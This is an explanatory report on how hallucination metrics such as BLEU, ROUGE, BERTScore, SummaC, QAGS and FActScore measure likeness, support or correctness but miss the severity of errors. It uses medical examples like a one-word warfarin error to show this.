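# Why overlap, consistency and accuracy scores miss the risk of LLM hallucinations in medicine, law and finance

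## What hallucination metrics measure, and what risk means

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Likely text is often true, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it, and models do produce fluent sentences that are wrong. Content that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination if it is false or if the document it should be based on doesn't support it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of detection methods, lists healthcare, finance and law among the fields where hallucinations raise safety concerns. Developers who want to show that a model hallucinates little, and buyers who want to check, mostly rely on a score.

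Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term "hallucination" to work on machine translation around 2019, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers on summarisation then used it for any passage that the input document does not support. As models improved, it came to cover factual errors as well.

Liu and colleagues use Sherlock Holmes to show how experts can disagree about what counts as a hallucination. A model is given a passage that places Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. It answers that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on open question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues would require evaluators to state what counts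 as true, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. Until an evaluator has made them, it is hard to know what a reported 40 per cent cut in hallucinations means.

### Faithfulness and factuality

An output is faithful if it agrees with its source (the document, record or retrieved passage it should be based on), and factual if it agrees with the facts of the world. This distinction goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), for which people marked unsupported passages in machine-written summaries of BBC articles.

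An output can pass either test and fail the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a document in which the most recent Summer Olympics took place on Mars in 2024. Responses to that one document can produce all four combinations of passing and failing the two tests.

| What the model writes about the latest Summer Olympics | Faithful to the document? | True? |
|---|---|---|
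| They took place in 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| They took place on Mars | Yes | No |
| They took place in Paris | No | Yes |
| They took place in Cape Town | No | No |

Suppose a referral letter gives a patient's dose as 50 mg when the clinic prescribed 5 mg. A summary that repeats the 50 mg will pass a test of faithfulness because it matches the letter, even though the dose is wrong. If the summary gives the dose as 5 mg, it is correct but unfaithful to the letter.

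Researchers disagree about how to treat output that is true but unfaithful to the source. Maynez and colleagues would accept a correct addition if it improves the summary, and they found one system that correctly added the year of an election when the article did not give it. *HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark with nine tasks, counts even a correct addition as a hallucination whenever the task supplies a source. One argument for the stricter rule is that more than 90 per cent of the additions from outside the article in the study by Maynez and colleagues were wrong. Those systems are long obsolete, so the figure is no guide to current models, but a reader who cannot see where an addition came from still has to check it.

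The other disputed case is the answer that has gone out of date. Bang and colleagues imagine a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. They don't count this as a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the model's training data, and they want separate benchmarks for factuality. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) instead treats "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination" as two kinds of hallucination. The narrower definition helps in choosing a remedy, since a model with old data needs new data. But the broad definition, which includes both kinds, suits questions of harm better, because an outdated dosing guideline can harm a patient even if it matches what the model learned.

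A reference is a text that people have written or approved as the expected answer, and it can differ from the source. Maynez and colleagues used as references the opening sentences that BBC journalists had written for their own articles. These sentences often contained true information that appeared nowhere else in the article. An output could therefore match the reference closely and still be unfaithful to the source.

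### Metrics and detectors

A metric scores a system from a set of its outputs, while a detector decides whether to flag a single output or one sentence of it. The two are easy to confuse because many metrics include a detector. *HALoGEN*, for example, splits each output into small factual units and automatically checks each one, and the results can then be combined into an overall rate.

Hallucination detectors need their own metrics. *CuraView* (2026) describes a detector that compares each sentence of a medical text with the patient's electronic record and labels it. The paper reports precision (the share of flagged sentences that really are hallucinations), recall (the share of hallucinations that the detector flags) and F1, which combines the two. A high F1 means that the detector performs well, but it doesn't measure how often the model that wrote the text hallucinates. A doctor who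 knows that a model's hallucination rate is 2 per cent still doesn't know whether a particular letter is among the 2 per cent. A detector might help if it flags the hallucination and somebody acts on the warning.

The common scores fall into three families. Overlap scores (BLEU and ROUGE are the best known) compare the wording of an output with the wording of a reference. Consistency checks test whether a source supports the claims in an output. Accuracy ratings compare an output with what a grader takes to be correct. The grader may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's work.

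Overlap, consistency and accuracy scores do not all measure the same quantity. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of metric on four datasets, with 37 language models, and found that most of them correlated weakly or not at all with one another. Only GPT-4 as a judge agreed with human labels fairly consistently, averaging 0.74 on a scale where guessing scores between 0.50 and 0.56. One consistency evaluator did about as well as chance. On two subsets of the data it labelled every response a hallucination, and because most responses there were hallucinations, its verdicts largely matched those of better metrics. The study covers only dialogue and question answering, and both the models and the judge are now old, but its results are still a reason not to treat a good score on one metric as a substitute for the others.

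### Severity and risk

A summary of a hospital record might get the patient's middle name wrong and also state that the patient has no known drug allergies when the record notes an allergy to penicillin. Both statements are false and unfaithful to the record, and each takes up a few words. The wrong name will probably take a clerk a minute to correct, if anyone notices it. The missed allergy may lead a doctor to prescribe penicillin, which can cause a fatal allergic reaction.

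That difference is one of severity, meaning how much harm an error would do if someone acted on it. Severity does not depend on whether the error is strictly a hallucination. If the summary had left out allergies altogether, it would have contained nothing false, but the danger would be much the same. Failing to include necessary information is called an omission.

People who work with these systems every day also seem to distinguish hallucination from harm. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of sustained LLM use, participants treated hallucinations as a routine nuisance and put outputs that would do damage if someone followed them in a separate category of harm. One participant asked about sterilising laboratory specimens and got advice to put ethanol on live frogs, which would have killed them.

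Risk is the expected harm from errors, which is how often they occur, go unnoticed and lead someone to act, multiplied by how severe they are. The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO 14971 is the international standard on risk management for medical devices, and its definition of risk has the same two components. AAMI (2019), the American association for medical instrumentation, adopted the standard word for word. The standard's introduction adds that manufacturers, doctors and patients can disagree about how acceptable a risk is, so even a correct figure for risk would not settle whether to use a device.

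In both texts, the probability is that of harm, not of error, and an error that a pharmacist catches harms nobody. Some of the technical literature uses "risk" more loosely. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each question a "risk budget", which is the largest tolerable share of bad answers among those that users see. This limits only how frequent bad answers are, so a system could stay within the budget even if every remaining error were a missed allergy.

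### From a good score to low risk

The case against reading the ordinary scores as evidence of safety has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Overlap scores, consistency checks and accuracy ratings measure likeness to a reference, support by a source, or correctness.
2. They count errors alike, or weight them by the amount of text involved.
3. The harm an error does depends on which error it is, who reads it and what that person does next.
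4. So a good score does not establish that the risk is low.

The first premise only restates what the scores compare, but the second is harder to defend. *Beyond Accuracy* (Doshi, 2026) states without qualification that existing hallucination metrics treat all errors as equally severe. Doshi's experiments do not really test this. They score the answers of a few small models with a new metric that weights risky medical phrases by hand-set severity, and they report no overlap or accuracy score for comparison. The new metric is itself an exception to the claim, and there are others. *CuraView* reports a separate F1 for sentences that the patient's record directly contradicts, which it describes as the most immediate clinical risk. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes a hallucination rate in which each claim has a severity value between 0 and 1,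 inferred from an LLM judge's output.

So the second premise is not true of every metric. It is more accurate as a description of common practice, and some of the exceptions are weaker than they look. *CuraView* grades a sentence by how clearly the evidence refutes it, not by how the error affects the patient. Its strictest category would therefore include a wrong middle name along with the missed allergy, since both contradict the record.

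*Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), written by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, supports the third premise. It defines a hallucination as a plausible error and divides such errors into benign and impactful ones. Whether an error is benign or impactful depends on the task, and how plausible it looks depends on the user's expertise. The label can also change later, because a detail that didn't matter when the device produced it may become impactful once someone bases a treatment decision on it.

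Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how the safety of advice depends on who receives it. They collected health and finance advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and had an LLM judge rate its safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for users with particular circumstances. The same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users, and scored 5 to 6 for users with little vulnerability. They had told the judge to weigh the likelihood of harm against its severity, so a score can account for severity and still be wrong because it assumes an average reader. The study is exploratory, and nobody validated the judge against human experts on a large scale, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The ratings also covered advice in general, not just advice containing hallucinations.

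People disagree about how much follows from this. The modest conclusion, that dangerous text can score highly, needs only one good example, and Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) supply one in *When Rubrics Fail*. They studied rubrics, the lists of criteria an LLM judge uses to mark medical answers. In their opening illustration, a safe answer and a copy with a hundredfold error in the dose receive indistinguishable scores. They then planted single errors in answers to questions from three medical benchmarks, and the damaged answer often received the same mark as the original. Clinical reviewers checked 117 of these pairs and judged in about 80 per cent of their reviews that the error would change diagnosis or management, although the two reviewers of a pair agreed only 69 per cent of the time.

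The same study suggests that such scores do carry some information about danger. Rubrics did better when their criteria named specific facts to check. With the most detailed rubrics, the paired score for correct answers against hard-to-spot hallucinations was 0.79, where 0.5 means no discrimination. When the researchers removed the fact-checking criteria, the score fell to 0.66 and the share of ties rose from under 4 per cent to 39 per cent. Criteria aimed at known error types, and checks against retrieved documents, also caught some errors the rubrics had missed, but they flagged some original answers too.

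Granstedt and colleagues argue that patients could fare worse with an AI model than with a conventional device, even if the model makes fewer impactful errors. Clinicians tend to recognise a conventional device's failures, while an AI model's errors may be plausible enough to get past them. Granstedt and colleagues therefore doubt that other things stay equal, which defenders of the ordinary scores have to assume if they argue that a system with fewer errors has fewer dangerous ones. The paper illustrates the point with a mock diagram and offers no outcome data, but an error count does leave out the share of errors that somebody catches in time.

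## Likeness to a reference: BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore

Someone has to write a good reference answer before an overlap score can be calculated. A program can then score thousands of outputs without anyone reading them. BLEU (2002) was developed for machine translation and ROUGE (2004) for summarisation, both as cheap ways to compare whole systems. Neither was designed to test for hallucination. BERTScore came later and is meant to compare meanings as well as words.

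### BLEU

Before BLEU, researchers usually judged machine translations by having a committee of people rate them. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) describes such ratings as too expensive for rapid development and hard to compare, since committees and criteria changed between evaluations. BLEU instead measures how close a translation is to one or more professional human translations.

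1. Count the matching n-grams. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "stop warfarin five" contains two 2-grams, "stop warfarin" and "warfarin five". For each n from 1 to 4, the program counts how many of the output's n-grams also occur in the reference.
2. Clip the counts. An n-gram can't earn more matches than the number of times it occurs in the reference. Without this rule, an output that repeated "warfarin" six times would get full marks for its single words. With it, the output gets one match out of six.
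3. Divide each clipped count by the number of n-grams in the output. This gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄. Their geometric mean is the fourth root of their product.
4. Multiply by a brevity penalty (BP), because precision alone would favour very short outputs. If the output has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller.

The whole formula is:

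BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Suppose the reference is "Stop warfarin five days before surgery" and the output is "Stop warfarin five days". Every n-gram in the output appears in the reference, so all four precisions are 1. But the output has four words and the reference has six, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 6/4), and BLEU is 0.61.

If no run of four words matches, p₄ is 0 and so is the whole score. This rarely matters in the original design, which adds up the counts over an entire test set before dividing, but it is a serious problem when scoring single answers. Many programs handle single answers by replacing the zeros with small numbers, which is called smoothing, and two programs that smooth differently will give the same sentence different scores.

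Papineni and colleagues compared BLEU with human ratings of 50 Chinese sentences, each translated into English by three machine systems and two people. The correlation was 0.99 with raters who knew only English and 0.96 with bilingual raters. But these figures compare the average scores of five translators, two of whom were human, so a metric could do well mostly by separating people from the machine systems of 2002. The result doesn't show that BLEU can distinguish a good sentence from a bad one.

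In French and Spanish tests, BLEU with short n-grams tracked ratings of adequacy (roughly, whether the meaning came across) more closely, while BLEU with longer n-grams better tracked fluency. Single words alone predicted adequacy best. The usual BLEU-4 includes longer n-grams, so it gives weight to fluency, which language models now do well even when they are wrong.

### ROUGE

Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), adapted the approach to summaries. Even a simple manual evaluation at the Document Understanding Conference, a summarisation contest, would have taken over 3,000 hours of human work. ROUGE-N turns BLEU's question around and measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains:

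ROUGE-N = matching n-grams ÷ n-grams in the reference

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. If there are several references, the program scores the output against each one and keeps the highest score.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the reference gives a recall, R, and dividing it by the length of the output gives a precision, P. Lin combines them with a weight β:

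ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × P ÷ (R + β² × P)

The contest used a β so large that only recall counted. Hallucination researchers commonly set β to 1, which gives the balanced average F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R). Many programs also report an F1 for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2.

ROUGE-1 scores differ depending on whether a paper reports recall or F1. The output "Stop warfarin five days before surgery. Take double the dose until then." has a perfect recall of 1 because it contains every word of the reference, and the invented second sentence doesn't lower recall. Its F1 is 0.67 because half of its words don't match the reference.

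Lin's example shows how little ROUGE depends on meaning. The reference is "police killed the gunman". The outputs "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares only the word pair "the gunman" with the reference. As Lin points out, ROUGE-L does better, giving the correct sentence 0.75 and the reversed one 0.5, but that is still half the maximum score for a sentence that swaps the killer and the victim.

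Lin tested ROUGE against human scores for content coverage, which measured how much of a human-written summary the machine's summary contained. This was reasonable for a contest in which the main worry was that systems would miss important points. But coverage scores don't measure whether a summary is true, so a metric can agree closely with them and still fail to detect false additions.

### BERTScore

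BLEU and ROUGE treat "surgery" and "operation" as a complete mismatch. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues introduced BERTScore in 2020 to address this. It uses BERT, an earlier language model, to turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how the token is used in its sentence. Tokens with related uses tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. BERTScore measures the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way.

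For every token in the reference, the program finds the most similar token in the output and then averages these best similarities. This is the recall. The precision does the same starting from the output:

R = average, over the reference's tokens, of the best similarity to any output token

P = average, over the output's tokens, of the best similarity to any reference token

BERTScore F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

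An optional weighting gives rare tokens more influence than common ones. That may help with drug names, but it does little for "not" or "stop", which are common words.

### One wrong word

Warfarin slows blood clotting, so patients often stop taking it before an operation to avoid excessive bleeding. Suppose the reference "Stop warfarin five days before surgery" is correct for a particular patient. One model generates "Start warfarin five days before surgery", which could cause a serious haemorrhage. Another generates "Patients should take no warfarin in the last five days before the operation", which is safe.

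Five of the dangerous output's six words match the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 5/6. They are in the right order, so ROUGE-L is also 5/6. For BLEU, the precisions for sequences of one, two, three and four words are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, and their product is 1/3. Both texts are the same length, so there is no brevity penalty, and the BLEU score is the fourth root of 1/3, or about 0.76.

The safe output has 13 words and shares only "warfarin", "five", "days" and "before" with the reference. Its recall is 4/6 and its precision is 4/13, for an F1 of 0.42. The shared words are again in the same order as in the reference, so ROUGE-L is the same. No run of four words matches, so BLEU without smoothing is 0.

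| Score | "Start warfarin…" (dangerous) | "Patients should take no warfarin…" (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (F1) | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| ROUGE-2 (F1) | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| BLEU-4, unsmoothed | 0.76 | 0 |

Even with smoothing, BLEU still scores the dangerous output higher than the safe one. A common smoothing method, which adds one to the match counts and totals for the longer n-grams, raises the safe output's score to 0.18 and the dangerous output's to 0.80.

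A common rule, discussed below, labels an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L is under 0.3. Both outputs pass. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would be worse, because it would reject only the safe output. No threshold can reject only the dangerous output, because it scores higher than the safe one.

Adding references can raise the ROUGE scores of correct answers that use other words, but it can never lower the score of a wrong answer, because the program takes the best match. If someone added the safe paraphrase as a second reference, the safe output would score 1, but "Start warfarin" would still score 0.83.

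"Discontinue warfarin five days before surgery" means the same as the reference, but it gets the same ROUGE and BLEU scores as "Start warfarin five days before surgery". Both replace one word of the reference with a word that isn't in it, and the scores don't depend on which word that is.

BLEU does distinguish between some one-word errors, but not by how harmful they are. "Stop warfarin five days after surgery" is also dangerous, because the patient would go into surgery still taking the drug. It scores 0.54 instead of 0.76 because a wrong word near the middle of a sentence breaks more n-grams than one at the edge.

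The penalty also shrinks as the text gets longer, because the score weights errors by the amount of text involved. One wrong word in a six-word instruction lowers ROUGE-1 by a sixth. If the same instruction were part of a 300-word discharge letter that otherwise matched its reference, ROUGE-1 would be 0.997. *Score* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) describes natural hazard response and infrastructure planning as fields where a useful answer has to convey the fine-grained details that decisions depend on. In a long answer, those details may be only a few words.

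BERTScore should do better on the paraphrase, because "surgery" and "operation" have similar vectors. But it probably lowers the score only slightly for the wrong verb. Even if "start" and "stop" had no similarity, five near-perfect matches out of six would give a score of about 0.83. In practice, opposites tend to have similar vectors because people use them in similar sentences, so the real score is likely higher.

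### ROUGE as a hallucination label

To test a hallucination detector, researchers need thousands of answers labelled right or wrong, and labelling by hand is slow. As a shortcut, many compute ROUGE-L between each answer and a reference and call the answer a hallucination if the score is low. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) found this practice common in recent work on detectors. They took their own threshold of 0.3 from a 2024 paper in *Nature*.

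Overlap scores also remain in wider use for judging answers. *The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering* (da Rocha Junqueira and Moreira, 2026) still describes BLEU, ROUGE and the similar METEOR score as the typical way to evaluate answers. According to *Beyond BLEU* (Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues, 2025), developers of biomedical, legal and scientific question-answering models routinely report such scores as their main results.

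Janiak and colleagues tested the shortcut on three sets of questions: TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open, which consists of real Google searches. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered between 3,600 and 4,200 questions from each set. The researchers labelled every answer twice, once by ROUGE-L with the 0.3 threshold and once with GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge comparing it with the reference.

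To find out which labels were better, three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. ROUGE and the judge each flagged 95.7 per cent of the answers that people considered wrong. But ROUGE's precision was only 0.401, against 0.736 for the judge, and its agreement with the human labels was 0.142, against 0.723, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

With 200 answers, only one set of counts reproduces these figures. People marked 70 answers as wrong and 130 as right.

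| Labelling method | Answers flagged | Flagged and wrong | Flagged but right | Wrong but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 167 | 67 | 100 | 3 |
| LLM judge | 91 | 67 | 24 | 3 |

ROUGE therefore missed no more wrong answers than the judge did, but it also flagged 100 of the 130 correct answers. This is the opposite of the "Start warfarin" error, so the study is weaker evidence that bad answers get good overlap scores than its title might suggest. *The Illusion of Progress*, as published in the proceedings of the EMNLP conference, describes ROUGE as having "high precision" and missing errors, although its own table shows the reverse. The preprint makes this mistake twice, and the published version corrects one instance.

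The false alarms come largely from answer length. In an example from Janiak and colleagues, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference is "1813". The model answered, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." One word out of twelve matches, so the recall is 1, the precision is 1/12 and the F1 is 0.15, well below the threshold. If the reference is one word and the answer is n words long and contains it once, ROUGE-L is 2/(n + 1), so any such correct answer of six words or more counts as a hallucination.

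The paper also has an example of the more dangerous mistake. A model was asked how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* had, and it answered "23 episodes" when the reference was "24 episodes". Half of the words match, so ROUGE-L is 0.5 and the wrong answer passes. The score would be the same if the wrong number were a drug dose.

ROUGE looks worse on these 200 answers than it would on an ordinary sample, because Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. An appendix describes the sample as consisting of such disagreements, but that can't be true of all 200, because both methods flagged at least 64 of the same 70 wrong answers. The precision of 0.401 is therefore not an estimate for answers in general. Measured against the judge's labels, which are an imperfect standard, ROUGE's precision on Mistral's answers across all three question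 sets was 0.63 when the model saw no example answers. That is still poor, but much higher than 0.401.

The gap between accuracy as measured by ROUGE and by the judge depends heavily on how the model words its answers. With no examples in the prompt, Mistral answered 7.8 per cent of the NQ-Open questions correctly by ROUGE's labels and 39.0 per cent by the judge's. With five short example answers to imitate, Llama's figures on the same questions were 28.1 per cent by ROUGE and 29.2 per cent by the judge.

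The study counted refusals as hallucinations, which complicates all of these numbers. Both the human checkers and the judge could mark an answer as a refusal, and in one setting Llama declined to answer 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions. A model that declines has not stated anything false, so in this report's terms it has not hallucinated. The difference between a refusal and a false answer is large for a patient. The reply "Please ask your surgeon" shares no words with the warfarin reference and gets a ROUGE-L of 0, while "Start warfarin" gets 0.83.

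### What the labels did to detectors

Bad labels can also make a detector look better than it is. Janiak and colleagues tested six detectors that need no reference. One uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model's output is under its own predictions. Another, semantic entropy, samples several answers to a question and measures how much they differ in meaning. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucination above a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

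The abstract reports that performance fell by up to 45.9 per cent when the judge's labels replaced ROUGE's. This refers to perplexity on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The 45.9 per cent is a share of the lower figure; measured against the starting value, as is normal, the drop is 31.5 per cent. It is the largest fall in a table of 36 comparisons, and in eight of them the detector did better with the judge's labels. Semantic entropy changed relatively little, and for Llama its average rose from 0.751 to 0.760.

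In the appendix, a "detector" that only measures the length of an answer had an average AUROC of 0.908 on Mistral's answers under ROUGE's labels, higher than any of the six real detectors. With the judge's labels, it fell to 0.644. So the ROUGE labels largely reflected answer length, and a detector could score well by picking up length. At least one seems to have done so. Eigenscore, which works from the model's internal states, correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

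In another experiment, the researchers repeated sentences within Mistral's answers up to four times. This added no new facts, but the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964. The paper presents this as proof that repetition can manipulate ROUGE scores, which is a little misleading because AUROC measures the detector's performance, not the answers' ROUGE scores. Repeating sentences normally lowers an answer's ROUGE-L F1. The added length probably pushed more correct answers below the threshold, making the labels even easier to predict from length.

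Length is still related to accuracy. When the researchers asked Mistral for answers of different lengths, its accuracy by the judge's labels fell from 69.7 per cent for the briefest answers to 60.4 per cent for detailed ones. A longer answer has more room for mistakes. In the main text, the researchers treat the drop as evidence that length contributes to hallucination, but in an appendix they deny that length is a direct cause and point out that models often become more accurate when they reason at length. The experiment can't settle whether length itself causes errors, because asking for detail changes more than the word count.

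Other automatic scores did not clearly improve on ROUGE. Janiak and colleagues tested how well several of these scores, including SummaC (a consistency check designed for summaries), separated answers the judge labelled correct from those it labelled hallucinations. The AUROC figures below are averages over the three question sets, with no example answers in the prompt.

| Score | Llama | Mistral |
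|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.878 | 0.825 |
| SummaC | 0.782 | 0.778 |
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.730 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.682 |

ROUGE did better than the scores meant to replace it. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so these results also suggest that much of the problem with ROUGE comes from the fixed cut-off of 0.3. ROUGE ranks answers fairly sensibly, at least for short factual questions, but the score that separates wrong answers from right ones varies with answer length. A team that had to use ROUGE could check a sample by hand to choose a threshold for its own model and task. That would reduce false alarms, but errors like "Start warfarin" would still score higher than correct paraphrases.

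These are small models from 2024 answering trivia. A newer model that follows instructions to be brief would produce fewer of the long answers that ROUGE mislabels, but ROUGE would still be calculated the same way.

### A specialist test

Nainia and colleagues trained Llama models to answer French questions about plant descriptions and compared overlap scores with an expert's judgement. A biodiversity specialist rated 100 of the answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including accuracy and completeness. All of the scores correlated weakly with the accuracy ratings: 0.22 for BLEU, 0.29 for ROUGE-L and 0.32 for BERTScore. A correlation of 0.32 means that BERTScore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in those ratings.

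The answers were mostly very good, with an average accuracy of 4.74 out of 5. That left little variation for any score to predict, which partly explains the weak correlation. Only one expert rated the answers, so nobody knows how far a second would have agreed.

According to the abstract, high-scoring answers may contain critical factual errors, but the expert gave all three examples printed in the paper 5 for accuracy. One example is about the colour of the hairs on the underside of a plant's leaflets. The model answered that the underside is covered with fairly dense, semi-erect white hairs, while the reference was "The hairs are white." The answer is correct and more informative than the reference, but its ROUGE-L is 0.22 and its BLEU is 1.7 out of 100. With the 0.3 threshold, it would count as a hallucination.

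The closest example to a dangerous answer with high scores lists the organs mentioned in a description but leaves out the peduncle, the stalk that carries the flower. It got a ROUGE-L of 0.80 and a BERTScore of 0.96, and the expert took one point off for completeness. The omission hardly matters here, but the scores would be just as high if it did.

Both this study and the one by Janiak and colleagues show more clearly that overlap scores reject good answers than that they accept bad ones. The evidence that they accept bad ones is mostly arithmetic and individual examples. The healthcare section describes tests on radiology reports that provide more direct evidence.

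### Where overlap scores work

The original reasons for using overlap scores still hold. Papineni and colleagues pointed out that a team can pay for reference translations once and reuse them, and that each evaluation takes seconds. The same program with the same settings will also give the same output the same score next year, whereas a committee's score can vary and an LLM judge's may change if its provider updates the model. A developer who changes a translation system daily needs some score each day, and a sudden fall in BLEU is a good reason to look at the outputs.

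Some of the faults matter less when comparing systems. A synonym that doesn't match the reference lowers the score of one sentence, but over thousands of sentences this will happen to two similar systems about equally often. Averaging over many sentences doesn't help if one system is more verbose, or if it makes rarer but worse mistakes.

ROUGE's recall can also detect some omissions, which many other checks can't. If the reference summary mentions a penicillin allergy and the output doesn't, the score falls, but only slightly, because the drop depends on the number of missing words. A program that lists the unmatched words would show a reviewer what is missing.

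Overlap scores are most reliable when only one wording is acceptable. A hospital might require a leaflet to reproduce an approved instruction exactly, or a law firm might want to check that a quoted contract clause matches the original. Any ROUGE-L score below 1 then means that the text has changed. If the approved instruction is "Stop warfarin five days before surgery", replacing "Stop" with either "Start" or the harmless "Discontinue" gives a score of 0.83. Both versions would fail the check, and someone would still have to read them to find out which one could hurt a patient.

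## Support by a source: factual-consistency checks

Nobody writes a reference discharge summary for each patient, so an overlap score would have nothing to compare the generated one with. A consistency check tests whether the source, in this case the patient's record, supports what the output states. It needs no reference summary, so a hospital could run the check on every generated summary before a doctor signs it. The result measures faithfulness to the record, and it is evidence of factuality only if the record is right.

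Factual-consistency checks have three main designs. Entailment classifiers compare sentences, question-based checks compare answers, and claim-based checks split the output into small statements and verify each one.

### Entailment classifiers

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). If the premise is "The patient takes warfarin every day", then "The patient takes a blood thinner" is an entailment, "The patient takes no medicines" is a contradiction, and "The patient is 70" is neutral. An NLI classifier gives each relation a probability. To check a summary, a program can use the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis.

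This worked badly at first. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, cite an early test in which ordinary NLI models were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. They traced the problem to length, because the models had learned from single sentences and now had to judge whole documents. In their example, a classifier gives a probability of 0.91 that a document entails a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supports the last sentence. Their own method, SummaC, goes sentence by sentence:

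1. Split the source and the summary into sentences.
2. Run the classifier on every pair of a source sentence and a summary sentence, and keep the probability of entailment.
3. For each summary sentence, keep only the highest of these probabilities, which is the best support that any one source sentence gives it.
4. Average the results over the summary.

The best supports in the example are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the score is 0.67. Deleting the third sentence would raise it to 0.985. The deletion would improve the text here, but the score would rise just as much if the third sentence were true and important and the classifier had failed to match it to the source.

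A second version of SummaC replaces step 3 with a small trained layer that uses all of a sentence's probabilities, not just the highest. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4 per cent on six datasets, 5 points above earlier methods. Balanced accuracy averages the share of consistent summaries that a checker passes and the share of inconsistent ones that it flags, so guessing gets 50 per cent.

AlignScore follows the same pattern with longer pieces of source. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the output into sentences. A model trained on seven kinds of language task scores each sentence against each chunk, and AlignScore then averages the sentences' best scores. Both methods have trouble with a sentence that combines facts from distant parts of the source, since no single piece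 supports all of it.

### Questions and answers

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduces QAGS, a metric based on the idea that a faithful summary and its source should give the same answers to the same questions. QAGS picks out names and noun phrases in the summary, and a language model writes questions to which these are the answers. The program discards poor questions and keeps 20. A second model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the summary. The score is the average word overlap (F1) between the paired answers.

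In their example, a summary of a rugby report credits Kevin Sinfield with his first try of the season, but the article credits Joel Moon. The question "Who scored their first try of the season?" therefore has a different answer in each text. A second question has no answer in the article. A third, about the length of a winning run, has the answer "six matches" in both texts. On these three questions alone, the score would be 1/3.

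Wang and colleagues criticise overlap scores for weighing every word equally, and their questions concentrate on the words that carry facts. But the questions all count equally, and comparing answers by their words again gives each word the same weight. If the record gives a dose of 5 mg and the summary gives 50 mg, one of the two words matches, so a tenfold overdose gets half marks on that question.

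*Q²* (2021) applies the method to dialogue systems that answer from a source. It adds an NLI model to compare the answers, so answers with the same meaning can match even when their wording differs.

### Counting supported claims

Claim-based checks use one formula:

score = supported claims ÷ all claims in the output

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) popularised checking text one fact at a time. It split machine-written biographies into "atomic facts", statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked each against Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit, because 40 per cent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Human checkers found that Wikipedia supported 42.5 per cent of InstructGPT's facts, 58.3 per cent of ChatGPT's and 71.5 per cent of those from the search-based PerplexityAI. Human checking cost about $4 per biography,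 so the paper also introduced an automatic version, in which a program retrieves Wikipedia passages and prompts a language model to label each fact true or false.

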